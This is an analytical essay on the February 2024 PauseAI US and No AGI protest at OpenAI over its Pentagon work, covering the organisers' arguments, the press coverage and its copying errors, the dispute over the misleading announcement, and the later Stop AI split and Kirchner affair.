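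The small ask fits awkwardly with the argument from trust. If OpenAI drops its rules whenever they get in the way, it could restore the ban on military use and drop it again a month later. When Max suggested the demand, Elmore first thought that OpenAI could promise not to work on weapons, then remembered that it had already said it wouldn't. A demand for a law against such work would have fit the argument better, but people who protest outside a company's office generally want to ask something of that company.

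Elmore had more hope for OpenAI's employees than for its management. She chose the end of the working day so that protesters could talk to them, and she thought the military news would trouble people who had joined a company that avoided military work. She believed, though she was not sure, that staff had voted several years earlier to affirm this position, and she again had the Charter in mind. More broadly, she thought OpenAI would find it harder to hire if working there became a little embarrassing. Military work could then help the campaign for a pause by making the leading developer a less attractive employer, whether or not the work had any bearing on AGI.

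The interviewer doubted it, saying that the attention in November had, if anything, united the staff behind Altman, and that protesters might just make them angry. Elmore agreed that her disapproval would not outweigh a great deal of money and supportive colleagues. She hoped to influence people who had not quite decided to take a job at OpenAI.

### A foot in the door

Another of the organisers' reasons for opposing the Pentagon work did not depend on OpenAI having broken any promise. Max, who raised it first, accepted that OpenAI was offering cybersecurity tools and still ruled out weapons. He worried that the company had unexpectedly moved closer to the military and that, if nobody objected, it would learn that it could move a little further next time. Elmore answered that she would rather complain that OpenAI had changed its rules and disregarded its board than argue about whether working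 with militaries was wrong in itself.

After the protest, she relied on Max's argument much more. She wrote to Samin that harmless work with the military "is a foot in the door to something more", and to Habryka that people who do not want AI weapons later are not so wrong to fear cybersecurity work today.

Max thought one step would make the next more likely because a company that meets no resistance expects none in future. This is plausible, and it justifies protesting early, while the work is still harmless. Elmore seems to have also expected the relationship itself to grow. She did not say how, but a supplier that has done one job for the Pentagon and knows its officials could plausibly be offered others.

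OpenAI had, however, kept its ban on developing weapons, and a clear line like that is a natural place for the changes to stop. The organisers would reply that the ban was in the same usage policy, which OpenAI could revise whenever it liked. Elmore had asked in some of her publicity how anyone could know that the next change would not allow weapons. The argument from trust helps her here even in its weakened form, because a rule that OpenAI has not promised to keep offers little protection against further changes.

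Refusing all military clients would also require OpenAI to give up the work it had announced on open-source security and suicide among veterans, which Samin considered beneficial. Elmore did not deny that this work might be good, but she wanted a boundary without exceptions, since a total ban is easier to monitor. In February 2024 it was reasonable to forecast that OpenAI would move towards weapons, but the organisers had no evidence yet that it was doing so.

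### People who came for a pause

Even if the foot-in-the-door argument is right, it is about AI weapons, and PauseAI US exists to stop AGI. Habryka saw little reason to think that engaging with the military raised the risk of extinction much. He did not think OpenAI's recent changes had made it more dangerous in that respect, or that reversing them would be progress.

Elmore did not answer this directly in her replies to him. She came closest in the earlier interview, where she said that an issue does not have to threaten extinction to be worth caring about, and that a very powerful system nobody can control would be bad enough. That explains why she might oppose AI weapons for their own sake, but it does not show that refusing military clients would slow the development of AGI or make it safer. The organisers could have argued, for instance, that military money would pay for larger models,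 or that governments would be reluctant to pause a technology their armies had come to rely on. They did not make that case, so Habryka's objection stands on this point.

He also worried that if he attended a PauseAI protest, the organisers might count him as support for pressing OpenAI on "some other random controversy", such as its military contracts. Conversely, Samin reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of the Pentagon work, and anyone using attendance to measure support for a pause would have counted them too. Elmore told The Inside View that people could write whatever they wanted on their signs and that the protest would be "a grab bag about OpenAI".

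A protest that brings together people with different concerns need not mislead anyone if the organisers are open about it. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told protesters at a 2026 march in London that they did not agree on everything and had come with different concerns, from safety to labour and art, but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Anyone who joined that march lent support to the one demand everyone there shared. In February 2024 the organisers attached a second demand to the pause, and a person who wanted only one of the two had no obvious way to show it except with a sign.

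## The organisers, the crowd and the slogans

Little of what the protesters' signs said is on record. Elmore and Samin both wrote about the protest soon afterwards, but mostly to argue about the announcement. VentureBeat interviewed both organisers and gave more space to their demands than to the scene outside the building.

### Outside the office

The timing worked, because the protesters caught OpenAI's engineers on their way home. VentureBeat wrote that they pleaded with the engineers to "quit their work" on advanced AI, which could mean resigning or only working on something else. KQED reported that some protesters at another OpenAI protest in May carried signs telling staff to quit their jobs, but the accounts of the February protest mention no such sign. VentureBeat does not report how any engineer responded.

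The only documented slogan comes from PauseAI's announcement, which invited readers to "tell OpenAI 'Stop working with the Pentagon!'" This is good evidence of what the organisers wanted the crowd to say, but it is unknown whether anyone chanted it. No account of the evening records any other chant.

In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin wrote that most of the signs "weren't clearly wrong". He presumably thought a few were, but he quotes none of them. He had sent Elmore a picture of his own sign the day before because he did not want to bring it if she objected. She approved it and told him she liked the sentiment, which supported the overall impression she wanted to give. He does not give the sign's wording.

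Press photographs add little to this account. VentureBeat's photograph shows Kirchner and Elmore standing in front of OpenAI's office. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* has a picture of a different PauseAI event, according to its caption, so it isn't evidence of the signs carried at this one. Fortune describes a scene from a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds up a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". She may well have carried a similar sign in February, but Fortune does not say when or where the scene was filmed.

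### How many people came, and why

VentureBeat put the crowd at "dozens". The Decoder used the same word, probably repeating VentureBeat. Elmore and Samin gave no number, and no firmer count has turned up.

Taken literally, "dozens" means at least 24, about the size of Elmore's protest at Meta. The February crowd may have been that size or two or three times as big. It was probably larger than the crowd in May, when KQED counted about a dozen people. But the May protest was on a Monday morning, when most people are at work, so the difference in turnout does not show that the Pentagon issue brought people out.

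The organisers recruited both friends and strangers. On 4 February Elmore gave a talk at an effective altruism conference, and two days later she held a live audio discussion about the protest on Twitter. In *Holly Elmore's shortform*, her page of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, she mentions a group chat for protesters and adds that others only see flyers or public events, so she could not reach everyone. She called the protest successful but did not say how she measured that.

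Most of the crowd probably came because they feared advanced AI. VentureBeat described AGI as the protesters' main fear, and the next day Samin talked to three participants who would all have been happy to attend a more general protest against OpenAI's race to build AGI. This is weak evidence, since nobody surveyed the crowd and Samin was probably most likely to talk to people who shared his concerns.

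The three or four pro-Palestinian activists, who would have been about a tenth of a crowd of thirty, wanted to speak out against military uses of AI that might be helping Israel. They are an exception to Elmore's rule that a small ask never brings in anyone new, although there is no sign that they went on to campaign for a pause. Samin attended despite his objections to the announcement, and he told a housemate who had lost interest in going that it was fine to protest against OpenAI without endorsing the organisers' central message.

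### The protest announced for Britain

PauseAI also announced a protest in the UK on the same day, but had not yet chosen the exact location. It was scheduled for 4 pm GMT (8 am in San Francisco), well before the main event.

The British protest may never have taken place. PauseAI's list of protests has only one entry for 12 February, the protest at OpenAI in San Francisco, and its separate summary of the movement's milestones also mentions only San Francisco for that month. The list even includes a gathering at University College London that was "not officially PauseAI", so the group would probably have listed a British protest if it had known of one. A few people could still have met without anyone recording it.

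### No AGI and the psychological threat

No AGI seems to have consisted of little more than Kirchner. VentureBeat called him the founder of a political group, but PauseAI US later described No AGI as the name under which he ran social media accounts and organised protests. PauseAI US also said it had done most of the organising for the 12 February protest.

Kirchner told VentureBeat that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place", whereas PauseAI US would accept AGI once it was safe. He feared what he called the psychological threat, that AGI would do everything for everyone, nobody would need a job, and people would lose much of the meaning they now find in work. The organisers also made this argument in their announcement, adding that it applies "even if AGI doesn't kill us".

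Making AGI safe would not resolve this objection, because an AGI that did exactly what people asked would still take over their work. It might even do so faster, because employers would trust it. The two groups could therefore campaign together as long as nobody knew how to make AGI safe. A solution would give Elmore less reason to object, but would not change Kirchner's objection.

The threat is more serious the more work AGI would take over. The organisers made it look worse by misquoting OpenAI's Charter, because AGI as the Charter defines it could still leave some work that people do best. Even if machines were better at everything, people might go on doing some things anyway, as they still play chess. Kirchner partly allowed for this when he said that people derive meaning from work "in our current society", since societies can change. But they change slowly, and someone who loses a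 career at fifty gets little comfort from the thought that later generations will find meaning elsewhere.

Kirchner's alternative was whole brain emulation. This would involve scanning a human brain in enough detail to capture its cells and their connections, and then running a model of it on a computer, so that the model thinks as the person did. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Kirchner said that it "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence", presumably because the resulting mind would start as a copy of a human one rather than being trained from scratch.

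This seems an odd remedy for the threat he described. If a company could emulate one good engineer, it could run thousands of copies, perhaps much faster than a living brain, and the living engineers would lose their jobs anyway. Emulation is a better answer to the fear that inhuman minds will displace human ones. VentureBeat quotes only one sentence from him on the subject, so he may have had a reply.

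Kirchner seems to have kept this view after he co-founded Stop AI later in 2024. In a press release from that year, quoted by WIRED, a Stop AI organiser said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced humans in making scientific discoveries and took over their jobs. WIRED does not name the organiser, but he was evidently Kirchner. He also said that both PauseAI and the idea of stopping AGI altogether might look radical to people in the technology industry but not to the general public. The polls that had encouraged Elmore showed support for regulation, which falls well short of a ban.

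### The quarrel over blocking doors

In February both groups told VentureBeat that they would probably protest again. They ended their alliance within the year in a dispute over whether to break the law.

*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) traces the split to Kirchner's friendship with Guido Reichstadter, whom he met through PauseAI in 2024. In 2022, Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike for two weeks in Miami over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court ending the constitutional right to abortion. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge. He and Kirchner bonded over the idea of using such methods against AI companies, which PauseAI did not allow.

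PauseAI US set out its rules in a public statement in November 2025:

- Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law.
- Organisers consult the authorities, and any security staff at the site, before a protest.
- Organisers check the signs and turn some away. They do not allow pictures of blood, for example, or figurative language that someone could take as a threat.
- One volunteer has the job of making sure that the protesters do not obstruct the pavement.

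According to the statement, the February 2024 protest met the group's standards on nonviolence and the law. Organisers may not yet have been checking every sign, since Elmore had told The Inside View before the protest that people could write whatever they wanted. She may have meant that they could choose their own topic, or the group may have become stricter later. Samin showed Elmore his sign on his own initiative, so his case does not show whether checks were routine.

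According to the statement, Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and preventing people from leaving. Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out." Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, also writes that the two men shared an interest in methods that PauseAI ruled out. The cause of the split is therefore fairly well established, but it is less clear whether they left in frustration or Elmore expelled them first.

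Someone who believes that a company may soon cause human extinction can reasonably think that a legal protest after office hours is too mild, and a blocked door is harder to ignore. But blocking a door also traps the employees, whom Elmore most hoped to win over in February, and could endanger them in an emergency.

Stop AI also asked for more than PauseAI did. On its event page *Next Protest at OpenAI*, the group demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and ban its development permanently. It argued that no experiment could show an AGI would stay safe indefinitely. A protester quoted in FOX 11's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* said that without such proof, companies should never build a system smarter than humans. Elmore accepted that developers might never find such proof. Stop AI had already concluded that they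 could not, so for its members a pause until AGI was safe meant a permanent ban.

Ahead of the protest that FOX 11 covered, Stop AI announced that six or more people planned a sit-in at the company's entrance, knowing that the police might arrest them. In February 2025, a year after the joint protest, police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of OpenAI's Mission Bay office, according to WIRED. Kirchner was among those arrested that month for blocking doors.

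### November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their office because of a reported threat from Kirchner, a former member of Stop AI. The lockdown and his disappearance are well established, but the accounts of what he did and said beforehand come from other people.

Stop AI said in a statement that Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week, after the member refused to give him access to the group's money. Fortune identifies the alleged victim as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Stop AI said Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence, which made the member fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group blocked his access to the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. It also said he had accepted responsibility when members met him later that day, and had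 agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. This account comes from his accusers, and Kirchner has not replied publicly.

The Atlantic interviewed some of those involved. *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which a man called Yakko recalls Kirchner saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police, but nothing came of it. They thought they could deal with the matter privately until Kirchner missed a court hearing over his February arrest. On the Friday morning they found his flat in West Oakland unlocked and empty.

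Just before 11 am that day, someone called the emergency services about a man who was allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED heard the suspect's name on an archived police radio recording, along with an allegation that he might have bought weapons to target other OpenAI sites. OpenAI's communications team told staff that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A senior security team member later wrote that there was no indication of an active threat, though employees were to remove their badges when they left.

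Fortune gave a more alarming account in April 2026, citing callers who told police that day that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". This conflicts with Stop AI's statement that it was "unaware of any specific threat" and had not believed that Kirchner had a weapon or any means of getting one. The callers may have known something that Stop AI did not, or a general warning may have become more specific as people passed it on, but neither WIRED nor Fortune establishes which.

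These reports may also come from fewer independent sources than it seems. Stop AI had warned the police and the security departments of the big AI companies, so OpenAI's message and the police alert could both have come from the same few worried members. The warning could still be right, and people who knew Kirchner were well placed to judge his state of mind. But the number of reports adds little to the evidence that he made a specific threat. Neither WIRED nor Fortune reports an attack on OpenAI's staff that day.

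Kirchner was still missing when Fortune published its article in April 2026. The latest report found on him, Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer* ("Resistance to AI is growing"), says nobody knows where he is. It is a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article from July 2026.

Stop AI has since distanced itself from both its founders, Reichstadter and Kirchner. It said in April 2026 that they had been removed in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence. Reichstadter went to jail in early December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, but he was not accused of violence.

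### Whether the protest movement bears some responsibility

Fortune revisited the affair because of a separate attack. On 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, but PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence.

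Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Fortune that the November lockdown had been a warning sign. She argued that if prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, some anxious young followers will turn to extreme action, even if nobody tells them to. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was too easy to lump together people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also warned that ignoring the fears of the peaceful majority could cause resentment.

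Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, but Kirchner doesn't fit it well. In February 2024 he talked to VentureBeat about the loss of meaning in a world without work rather than imminent extinction, and PauseAI US had parted from him because he wanted to break the law. Her argument also goes too far if it means that nobody should describe a danger they sincerely believe in. It better supports having strict rules like those PauseAI US adopted, and taking it seriously when a member says he is finished with nonviolence.

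Accounts from 2024 support PauseAI US's claim in November 2025 that its joint protest with Kirchner had been lawful and peaceful, though the group had an obvious motive to stress this. VentureBeat described pleading rather than obstruction, and none of the sources found reports violence at the event. Samin, who was about to accuse Elmore of deception and so had good reason to mention any trouble, wrote that the protest "went mostly well" and that most of the people in it "were doing a great job".

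## How the press reported the protest

Much of the coverage goes back to a single VentureBeat article, which other sites rewrote. VentureBeat took its own photograph outside the office and interviewed both organisers. Bloomberg ran an item in a newsletter dated 13 February. PauseAI's list of coverage, *Press Materials & Media Coverage*, also has headlines from Futurism, ReadWrite and NewsBytes. The list omits The Decoder's report and Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT, Swamped with Protesters*.

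The table compares these seven reports. The entries for Bloomberg, ReadWrite, Futurism and NewsBytes are based only on their headlines, as PauseAI lists them, and a dash marks anything the headline doesn't show.

| Outlet | Headline | Military work or AGI first? | Pentagon work described as cybersecurity? | People quoted | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | "Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI" | Military in the headline, AGI in the text | No | Elmore and Kirchner | Reported from the scene |
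| Bloomberg | "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work" | Military | – | – | – |
| ReadWrite | "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests" | Military | – | – | – |
| The Decoder | "Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office" | AGI | Yes | No protesters | Rewrite of VentureBeat |
| Futurism | "AI protesters swarm OpenAI HQ in San Francisco" | Neither | – | – | – |
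| NewsBytes | "Protestors surround OpenAI office calling for AI boycott" | Neither | – | – | – |
| Jobs & Hire | "OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT, Swamped with Protesters …" | Military in the headline, AI development in the text | No | Both organisers, second-hand | Rewrite of VentureBeat |

Four of the seven outlets mentioned the military or the Pentagon in their headlines, and two mentioned AGI. Bloomberg was the most definite, calling military work the focus of the protest. The Decoder, by contrast, named only AGI.

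VentureBeat's headline mentioned both the military and AGI, with the military first. But its article opened with the rally against OpenAI's development of AI, put AGI ahead of the military when summarizing the protesters' message, and didn't mention the usage policy until the fourth paragraph. Jobs & Hire similarly began its headline with the deleted ban on military use and its article with opposition to AI development. Someone at each outlet seems to have considered AGI the more important story but thought the military would make a better headline.

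The Decoder and Jobs & Hire both worked from the same VentureBeat article, so the difference between their headlines reflects what two editors picked out of it and isn't further evidence of what the protesters cared about.

ReadWrite's headline begins with almost the same words as the slogan in PauseAI's announcement, "Stop working with the Pentagon!" The writer could have copied them from there or from another report, so the headline is not evidence that anybody shouted those words.

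The coverage included little from OpenAI. Neither VentureBeat nor the sites that rewrote its article printed a comment from the company about the protest, and VentureBeat does not say whether it asked for one. The Decoder partly made up for this with older material. It reported Altman's view that making language models bigger was unlikely to produce AGI without another breakthrough, and described OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which works on preventing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Neither point addresses the protesters' complaint about the Pentagon, though the first is relevant to how urgent a pause is.

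### Copies of copies

A misspelt name helps to show which outlets copied from others. The organisers' announcement gives the name as Sam Kirchner, but VentureBeat spells it "Kirchener". CryptoRank's *Protesters Rally Against OpenAI’s Military Ties and AGI Development*, a repost of an article from the cryptocurrency site Cryptopolitan, has the same misspelling. Jobs & Hire spells it "Kitchener".

Two other reports show signs of having been rewritten from VentureBeat's. When VentureBeat quoted Elmore on the usage policy, it inserted "[and military contract]" to clarify her meaning. Jobs & Hire paraphrased her but kept the brackets. CryptoRank said that the "AI Impact Tour in New York", an event held with Microsoft, had "amplified" the protesters' stance. The AI Impact Tour was a VentureBeat event series, so the rewriter had probably mistaken an advertisement on the page for part of the story.

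The same copying also changed the substance of the coverage. The organisers had written that, according to TIME, OpenAI "would be taking the Pentagon as a client", a description that nobody had firmly established. VentureBeat, which quoted from the announcement, wrote that "it was reported that OpenAI took on the Pentagon as a client" without saying who had reported it. Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank then repeated the word "client". A reader of all three articles might count three confirmations, though the wording most likely came from the organisers.

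Elmore's remark about Altman and the board also changed as other outlets reported it. She told VentureBeat that in November the directors "couldn't fire him", and VentureBeat printed this without adding that they had fired him and he had returned. Jobs & Hire referred to "Sam Altman's conflicting statements about board authority", although Elmore had mentioned only one statement by him, which she said events had contradicted. CryptoRank later described a "fluctuation in OpenAI's stance" on executive accountability, a claim that is hard to check because it doesn't refer to any particular event.

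The Decoder was more careful and credited VentureBeat by name, but it was imprecise too. It attributed the demand for external regulation to both groups, although VentureBeat had quoted only Elmore as making it. It also turned Kirchner's worry that people would lose the meaning they find in work into a worry about losing "the meaning of human life".

The Decoder improved on its source by adding that OpenAI was "reportedly working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects". Makanju had told Bloomberg about this work in Davos a month earlier, and "reportedly" probably refers to that interview. VentureBeat didn't describe the work, though one clause would have been enough. Its article mentioned "the militarization of AI" and, among the protesters' concerns, "the autonomy of warfare", so readers could naturally guess that OpenAI was helping with weapons, and nothing in the article suggested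 otherwise.

None of the rewrites credits Bloomberg's newsletter item. Bloomberg may well have had its own reporter at the protest, which would make two independent accounts, but the headline alone isn't enough to confirm it.

### "Swarm", "surround" and "boycott"

VentureBeat, which was at the protest, wrote that protesters "gathered". Outlets further from the scene used stronger words in their headlines, writing that protesters swarmed OpenAI's headquarters, surrounded it, or swamped the company.

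"Swarm" suggests a large, moving mass of people, but the only figure anyone gave was "dozens". A link titled "Protesters Swarm OpenAI", probably to the 2024 report, appears at the foot of Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, Futurism's article on the November 2025 lockdown. By March 2026 another Futurism writer, Landymore, had used slightly milder wording, writing in *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* that dozens of activists "thronged near the entrance". This is a fair description if they stood close together, since a few dozen people can fill the space around a door.

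"Surround" is harder to defend. Protesters were reportedly outside the building as employees left, but nobody describes protesters on every side of it or anyone being unable to get out. "Swamped" would mean that OpenAI could not cope, which nobody reported either.

The word "boycott" in NewsBytes's headline misdescribed the demand. PauseAI's announcement asked OpenAI to turn away a customer and did not ask anyone to give up ChatGPT. The closest thing to a boycott was the plea to engineers to quit their work on advanced AI, which is perhaps what the headline writer had in mind. Readers who saw only the headline would not have learned that the protesters wanted a pause or that they objected to military work.

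The pictures were also poor evidence. Jobs & Hire used a stock photograph captioned "Protesters". The Decoder said that its picture came from another demonstration, but only in a German caption to an English article. Many readers probably assumed that the pictures showed the protest at OpenAI's headquarters.

### What the small ask achieved

Elmore thinks a small demand gives the press a reason to run a story, while most onlookers only take in "Pause AI". The coverage supports the first claim much better than the second.

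The press evidently took up the military angle. The four headlines in the table mention OpenAI's military ties, as do CryptoRank's and one that PauseAI lists without naming an outlet, "OpenAI faces protests over military collaboration and AGI concerns". The protest accounts for six of the twenty-odd entries on PauseAI's list, which is a lot for an hour and a half on a Monday evening. Bloomberg is the best example of Elmore's method working, because it had published the interview about the Pentagon work in January and a protest against that work was a natural follow-up.

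The outlets might have covered the protest even without the military issue. OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, and its chief executive had been fired and reinstated three months earlier. In May, San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED, covered a smaller protest at the company under a headline about the pause itself, *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*. That protest was also timely, because OpenAI was presenting a new model that day and governments were about to discuss AI in Seoul. But neither event added a second demand that would compete with the pause for space in the headline. A campaign like this may benefit more from timing its protests to coincide with news than from adding a topical demand.

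Other headlines on PauseAI's list also include the demand for a pause. One reads "PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models", and another mentions protesters who "call for AGI pause". Reporters were clearly able to put this demand in a headline when it was a protest's main message. However, campaigners are more likely to save headlines they like, and the list doesn't show how many editors ignored those protests altogether.

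Only one of the seven February headlines, The Decoder's, contains the word "pause", and there it is part of the group's name. Elmore may still have been right about passers-by, who saw the signs and perhaps a banner. People who only saw a headline in their news feed were more likely to remember the military work.

The demand appeared further into the articles. VentureBeat quoted Elmore stating it, including the condition that the pause should last until AGI is safe. Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank kept the condition but dropped the word "frontier", which changed the demand from halting work on the most advanced systems to halting AGI development in general. The Decoder wrote more loosely that the groups wanted to "slow or even stop" the development of AGI, but it linked to PauseAI's guides to the arguments.

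The coverage mostly left out the reason for the protest. Near the top of their announcement, the organisers had written that hundreds of scientists were warning that AI smarter than humans "could cause the end of humanity". They also cited the 33,000 signatures and Altman's own remark about hitting the brakes. VentureBeat's article includes none of this, and the three sites that rewrote it also don't mention that the protesters feared human extinction. The Decoder's report mentions catastrophe only in the passage about OpenAI's Preparedness Team, so the company appears to be worrying about disaster while the protesters worry about jobs and power.

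VentureBeat reported that Elmore wanted a pause until AGI was safe, but did not explain what "safe" meant. An indefinite worldwide pause is an enormous demand, and whether it seems reasonable depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. It is at least a proportionate response if AI might kill everyone, but most readers would sooner consider retraining or a tax if the danger is that people will be out of work and have little to do.

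VentureBeat's article explains Kirchner's fear of a world in which nobody needs a job more fully than any other fear. This was the junior partner's argument, which the announcement had used as a fallback. The article left out the announcement's main argument.

The small demand may not fully explain this coverage. Elmore may have talked about extinction and the reporter may have left it out, or she may have kept to the subject of her press release. But VentureBeat quoted the announcement's passage about the Pentagon, which contained the organisers' explicit demand, and a reporter looking for the point of the protest would naturally choose that passage.

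The demand for outside regulation was the one the press reported along with its reasons. VentureBeat quoted Elmore's view that self-governance was not enough, then gave her two examples, the board and the usage policy. Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank reported both her conclusion and some version of the evidence. The military issue was useful because it was recent and easy to understand, and readers could see the point without believing anything about future AI. The small demand worked rather well as publicity for regulating AI companies. It did much less for a pause, because someone can agree with everything Elmore said about OpenAI's promises and still reject a pause.

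When OpenAI made a new agreement with the Defense Department in early 2026, Landymore recalled the February 2024 protest as an earlier case of people objecting to the company's "cooperation with the military", but did not mention AGI or a pause. He had good reason to focus on the military issue because his article was about a military deal, and he might not have mentioned the protest at all if it had been only about AGI.

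## Whether the announcement misled people

People who argued about the announcement after the protest often mixed up two complaints. The first was that early versions falsely said OpenAI had changed its "charter" so that it could work with the Pentagon. Elmore corrected this before the protest. The second came from Samin, who objected that the corrected text still told readers OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, but not what for.

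### The wrong document

Elmore explained her error in a comment that Samin reproduced under his post, *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*. She had drafted the press release weeks before the event, quoted OpenAI's Charter early on, and then called the usage policy the "charter" too. Her proofreaders missed it, presumably because the sentences still made sense and only someone thinking about both documents would have noticed. She also made the mistake in conversation, and hearing herself repeat it led her to half believe that OpenAI had crossed a much more serious line than it had.

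She was horrified when she noticed the mistake, because it could have slandered the company. She spent hours tracking down where she had made it and who might have repeated it. In the announcement, she changed "charter" to "usage policy" and added a note that an earlier version had got this wrong, which was more open than OpenAI had been about dropping its ban. She also told the protesters straight away and explained that changing a usage policy was much less bad than changing a charter.

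The correction can't have reached everyone, and anyone who saw only an early version would have believed something false and fairly damaging about OpenAI. But most corrections have this problem, and Samin accepted this one. He called the error "an honest and corrected mistake" and said he was complaining about something else.

Elmore replaced the word but kept the rest of the paragraph, which she had written believing that OpenAI had rewritten its founding principles. The accusation therefore remained as serious as before, although the facts behind it were less serious than she had believed. Habryka sympathised, and thought that running a protest takes a kind of courage and defiance that is hard to combine with rethinking what the protest is about. Elmore explained that she was busy with logistics, panicked, and wanted the wrong word gone at once.

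### What the corrected paragraph told readers

PauseAI placed the disputed four-sentence paragraph between two passages warning that AI could end humanity, under an invitation to tell OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon. Readers therefore came to it already thinking about very dangerous machines.

The paragraph starts by saying that on 10 January OpenAI deleted language that ruled out "activities that have a high chance of causing harm" such as "military and warfare". OpenAI did delete such language, though the organisers quoted part of it loosely. They left out that OpenAI had replaced it with a new ban on harming people and still forbade weapons. The organisers could defend the sentence word by word, but someone who had never seen the policy would wrongly think that OpenAI had stopped forbidding harmful activities in general, with warfare as one example. Samin pointed this out too,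 although most of the argument was about the next sentence.

That sentence begins with "Then" and tells readers that, according to TIME, OpenAI would be taking the Pentagon as a client. The press had reported that the two were working together, and Samin conceded it was "technically true" that OpenAI wanted the Pentagon as a client. But an uninformed reader would also infer two other things. One is that OpenAI lifted the ban so that it could work with the Pentagon. Samin thought this was false too, but the organisers were closer to the truth than he was, because OpenAI had told Army Technology and other outlets that it changed the policy partly so that it could discuss such work.

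Readers could also infer that OpenAI would help the Pentagon with "military and warfare", the activities it had just stopped forbidding. Jason, a commenter under Samin's post, explained how the wording leads to this inference. The word "client" doesn't specify the work, so readers look for a clue in the previous sentence, which is about harm and war, and "Then" connects the two sentences. Nothing public supported the inference. OpenAI had described cybersecurity tools and early talks on preventing suicide among veterans.

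The announcement's demand that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients covered more than readers could tell. Anyone who turned up to oppose AI weapons was also asking OpenAI to stop helping secure civilian software.

The paragraph ends with the conclusion that OpenAI cannot be trusted if it revises its "ethical and safety boundaries" out of convenience. Whether a usage policy is such a boundary is a separate dispute, but a reader who reaches this point will probably think that OpenAI gave up a principle against warfare to sell to the military, and judge the company's honesty on that basis.

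Habryka called the overall effect of the announcement a "rhetorical trick". He thought it relied on people's feeling that the military is bad because weapons are bad, although cybersecurity is far from what most people imagine when they hear that a company works with the military. The word "trick" implies a purpose that he couldn't have known, and he said he wasn't confident about what had happened. But his description of how the text affects readers seems right.

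### What else was public by then

Samin's own summary was a little too reassuring. He wrote that OpenAI "only" worked with DARPA on open-source cybersecurity and had talks about suicide among veterans. But on 31 January, before the protest, Maynard Holliday, an assistant secretary of defense, announced that the Defense Department was preparing a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with the company (Roaten, 2024, *Pentagon to ink CRADA with OpenAI*). Under this type of contract, a government body and a private firm do research together. Holliday expected to sign within a few months, though he also said the agreement was "not anywhere near finalised".

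Holliday gave no details of the work, but he said that OpenAI had asked his department for use cases to pilot. He also said that the Pentagon would have to train language models on its own data before it could trust them. So OpenAI was looking for more military uses, and outsiders did not know which ones it would get.

A future agreement of unknown scope is a good reason to worry about where the relationship was heading, and it makes "would be taking the Pentagon as a client" sound less exaggerated. It does less to support the organisers' text, because the announcement didn't mention the agreement and neither Elmore nor Samin brought it up in the dispute. Holliday said nothing about weapons. Readers who assumed that OpenAI had agreed to help with combat were still assuming something that nobody had reported.

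OpenAI later agreed to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified systems. That makes the organisers look right about where the company was heading, but it doesn't make their description of early 2024 any more accurate.

### Could the organisers have named the work?

Elmore's main defence of the wording was that space is short. She told Samin that in advocacy "you can't just keep adding more text like on LessWrong", because a message has to make sense to many different people. She is right about signs and slogans, where nobody expects an explanation of what DARPA does.

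The disputed paragraph is 92 words long, though, and journalists had named the work in far fewer. Bloomberg Law did it in a headline, "OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects". Stars and Stripes opened its report with the veterans, so its readers would have started from almost the opposite impression to the one the announcement gave. The organisers also found room elsewhere on the page for Altman's joke about a guessing game. Here is a version of the paragraph that includes the missing facts and keeps the demand:

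> On 10 January, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy. It still forbids weapons work, and it says it is helping the Pentagon with cybersecurity and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. But each military project makes the next one easier, and OpenAI can drop the rule on weapons as quietly as it dropped this one. On 12 February, we will demand that OpenAI end its work with the Pentagon and refuse all military clients.

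This version has 81 words. It still supports the demand, but through worry about what OpenAI may do next rather than anger about what it has done. That worry was Elmore's actual view, at least as she put it after the protest, when she called harmless military work a foot in the door.

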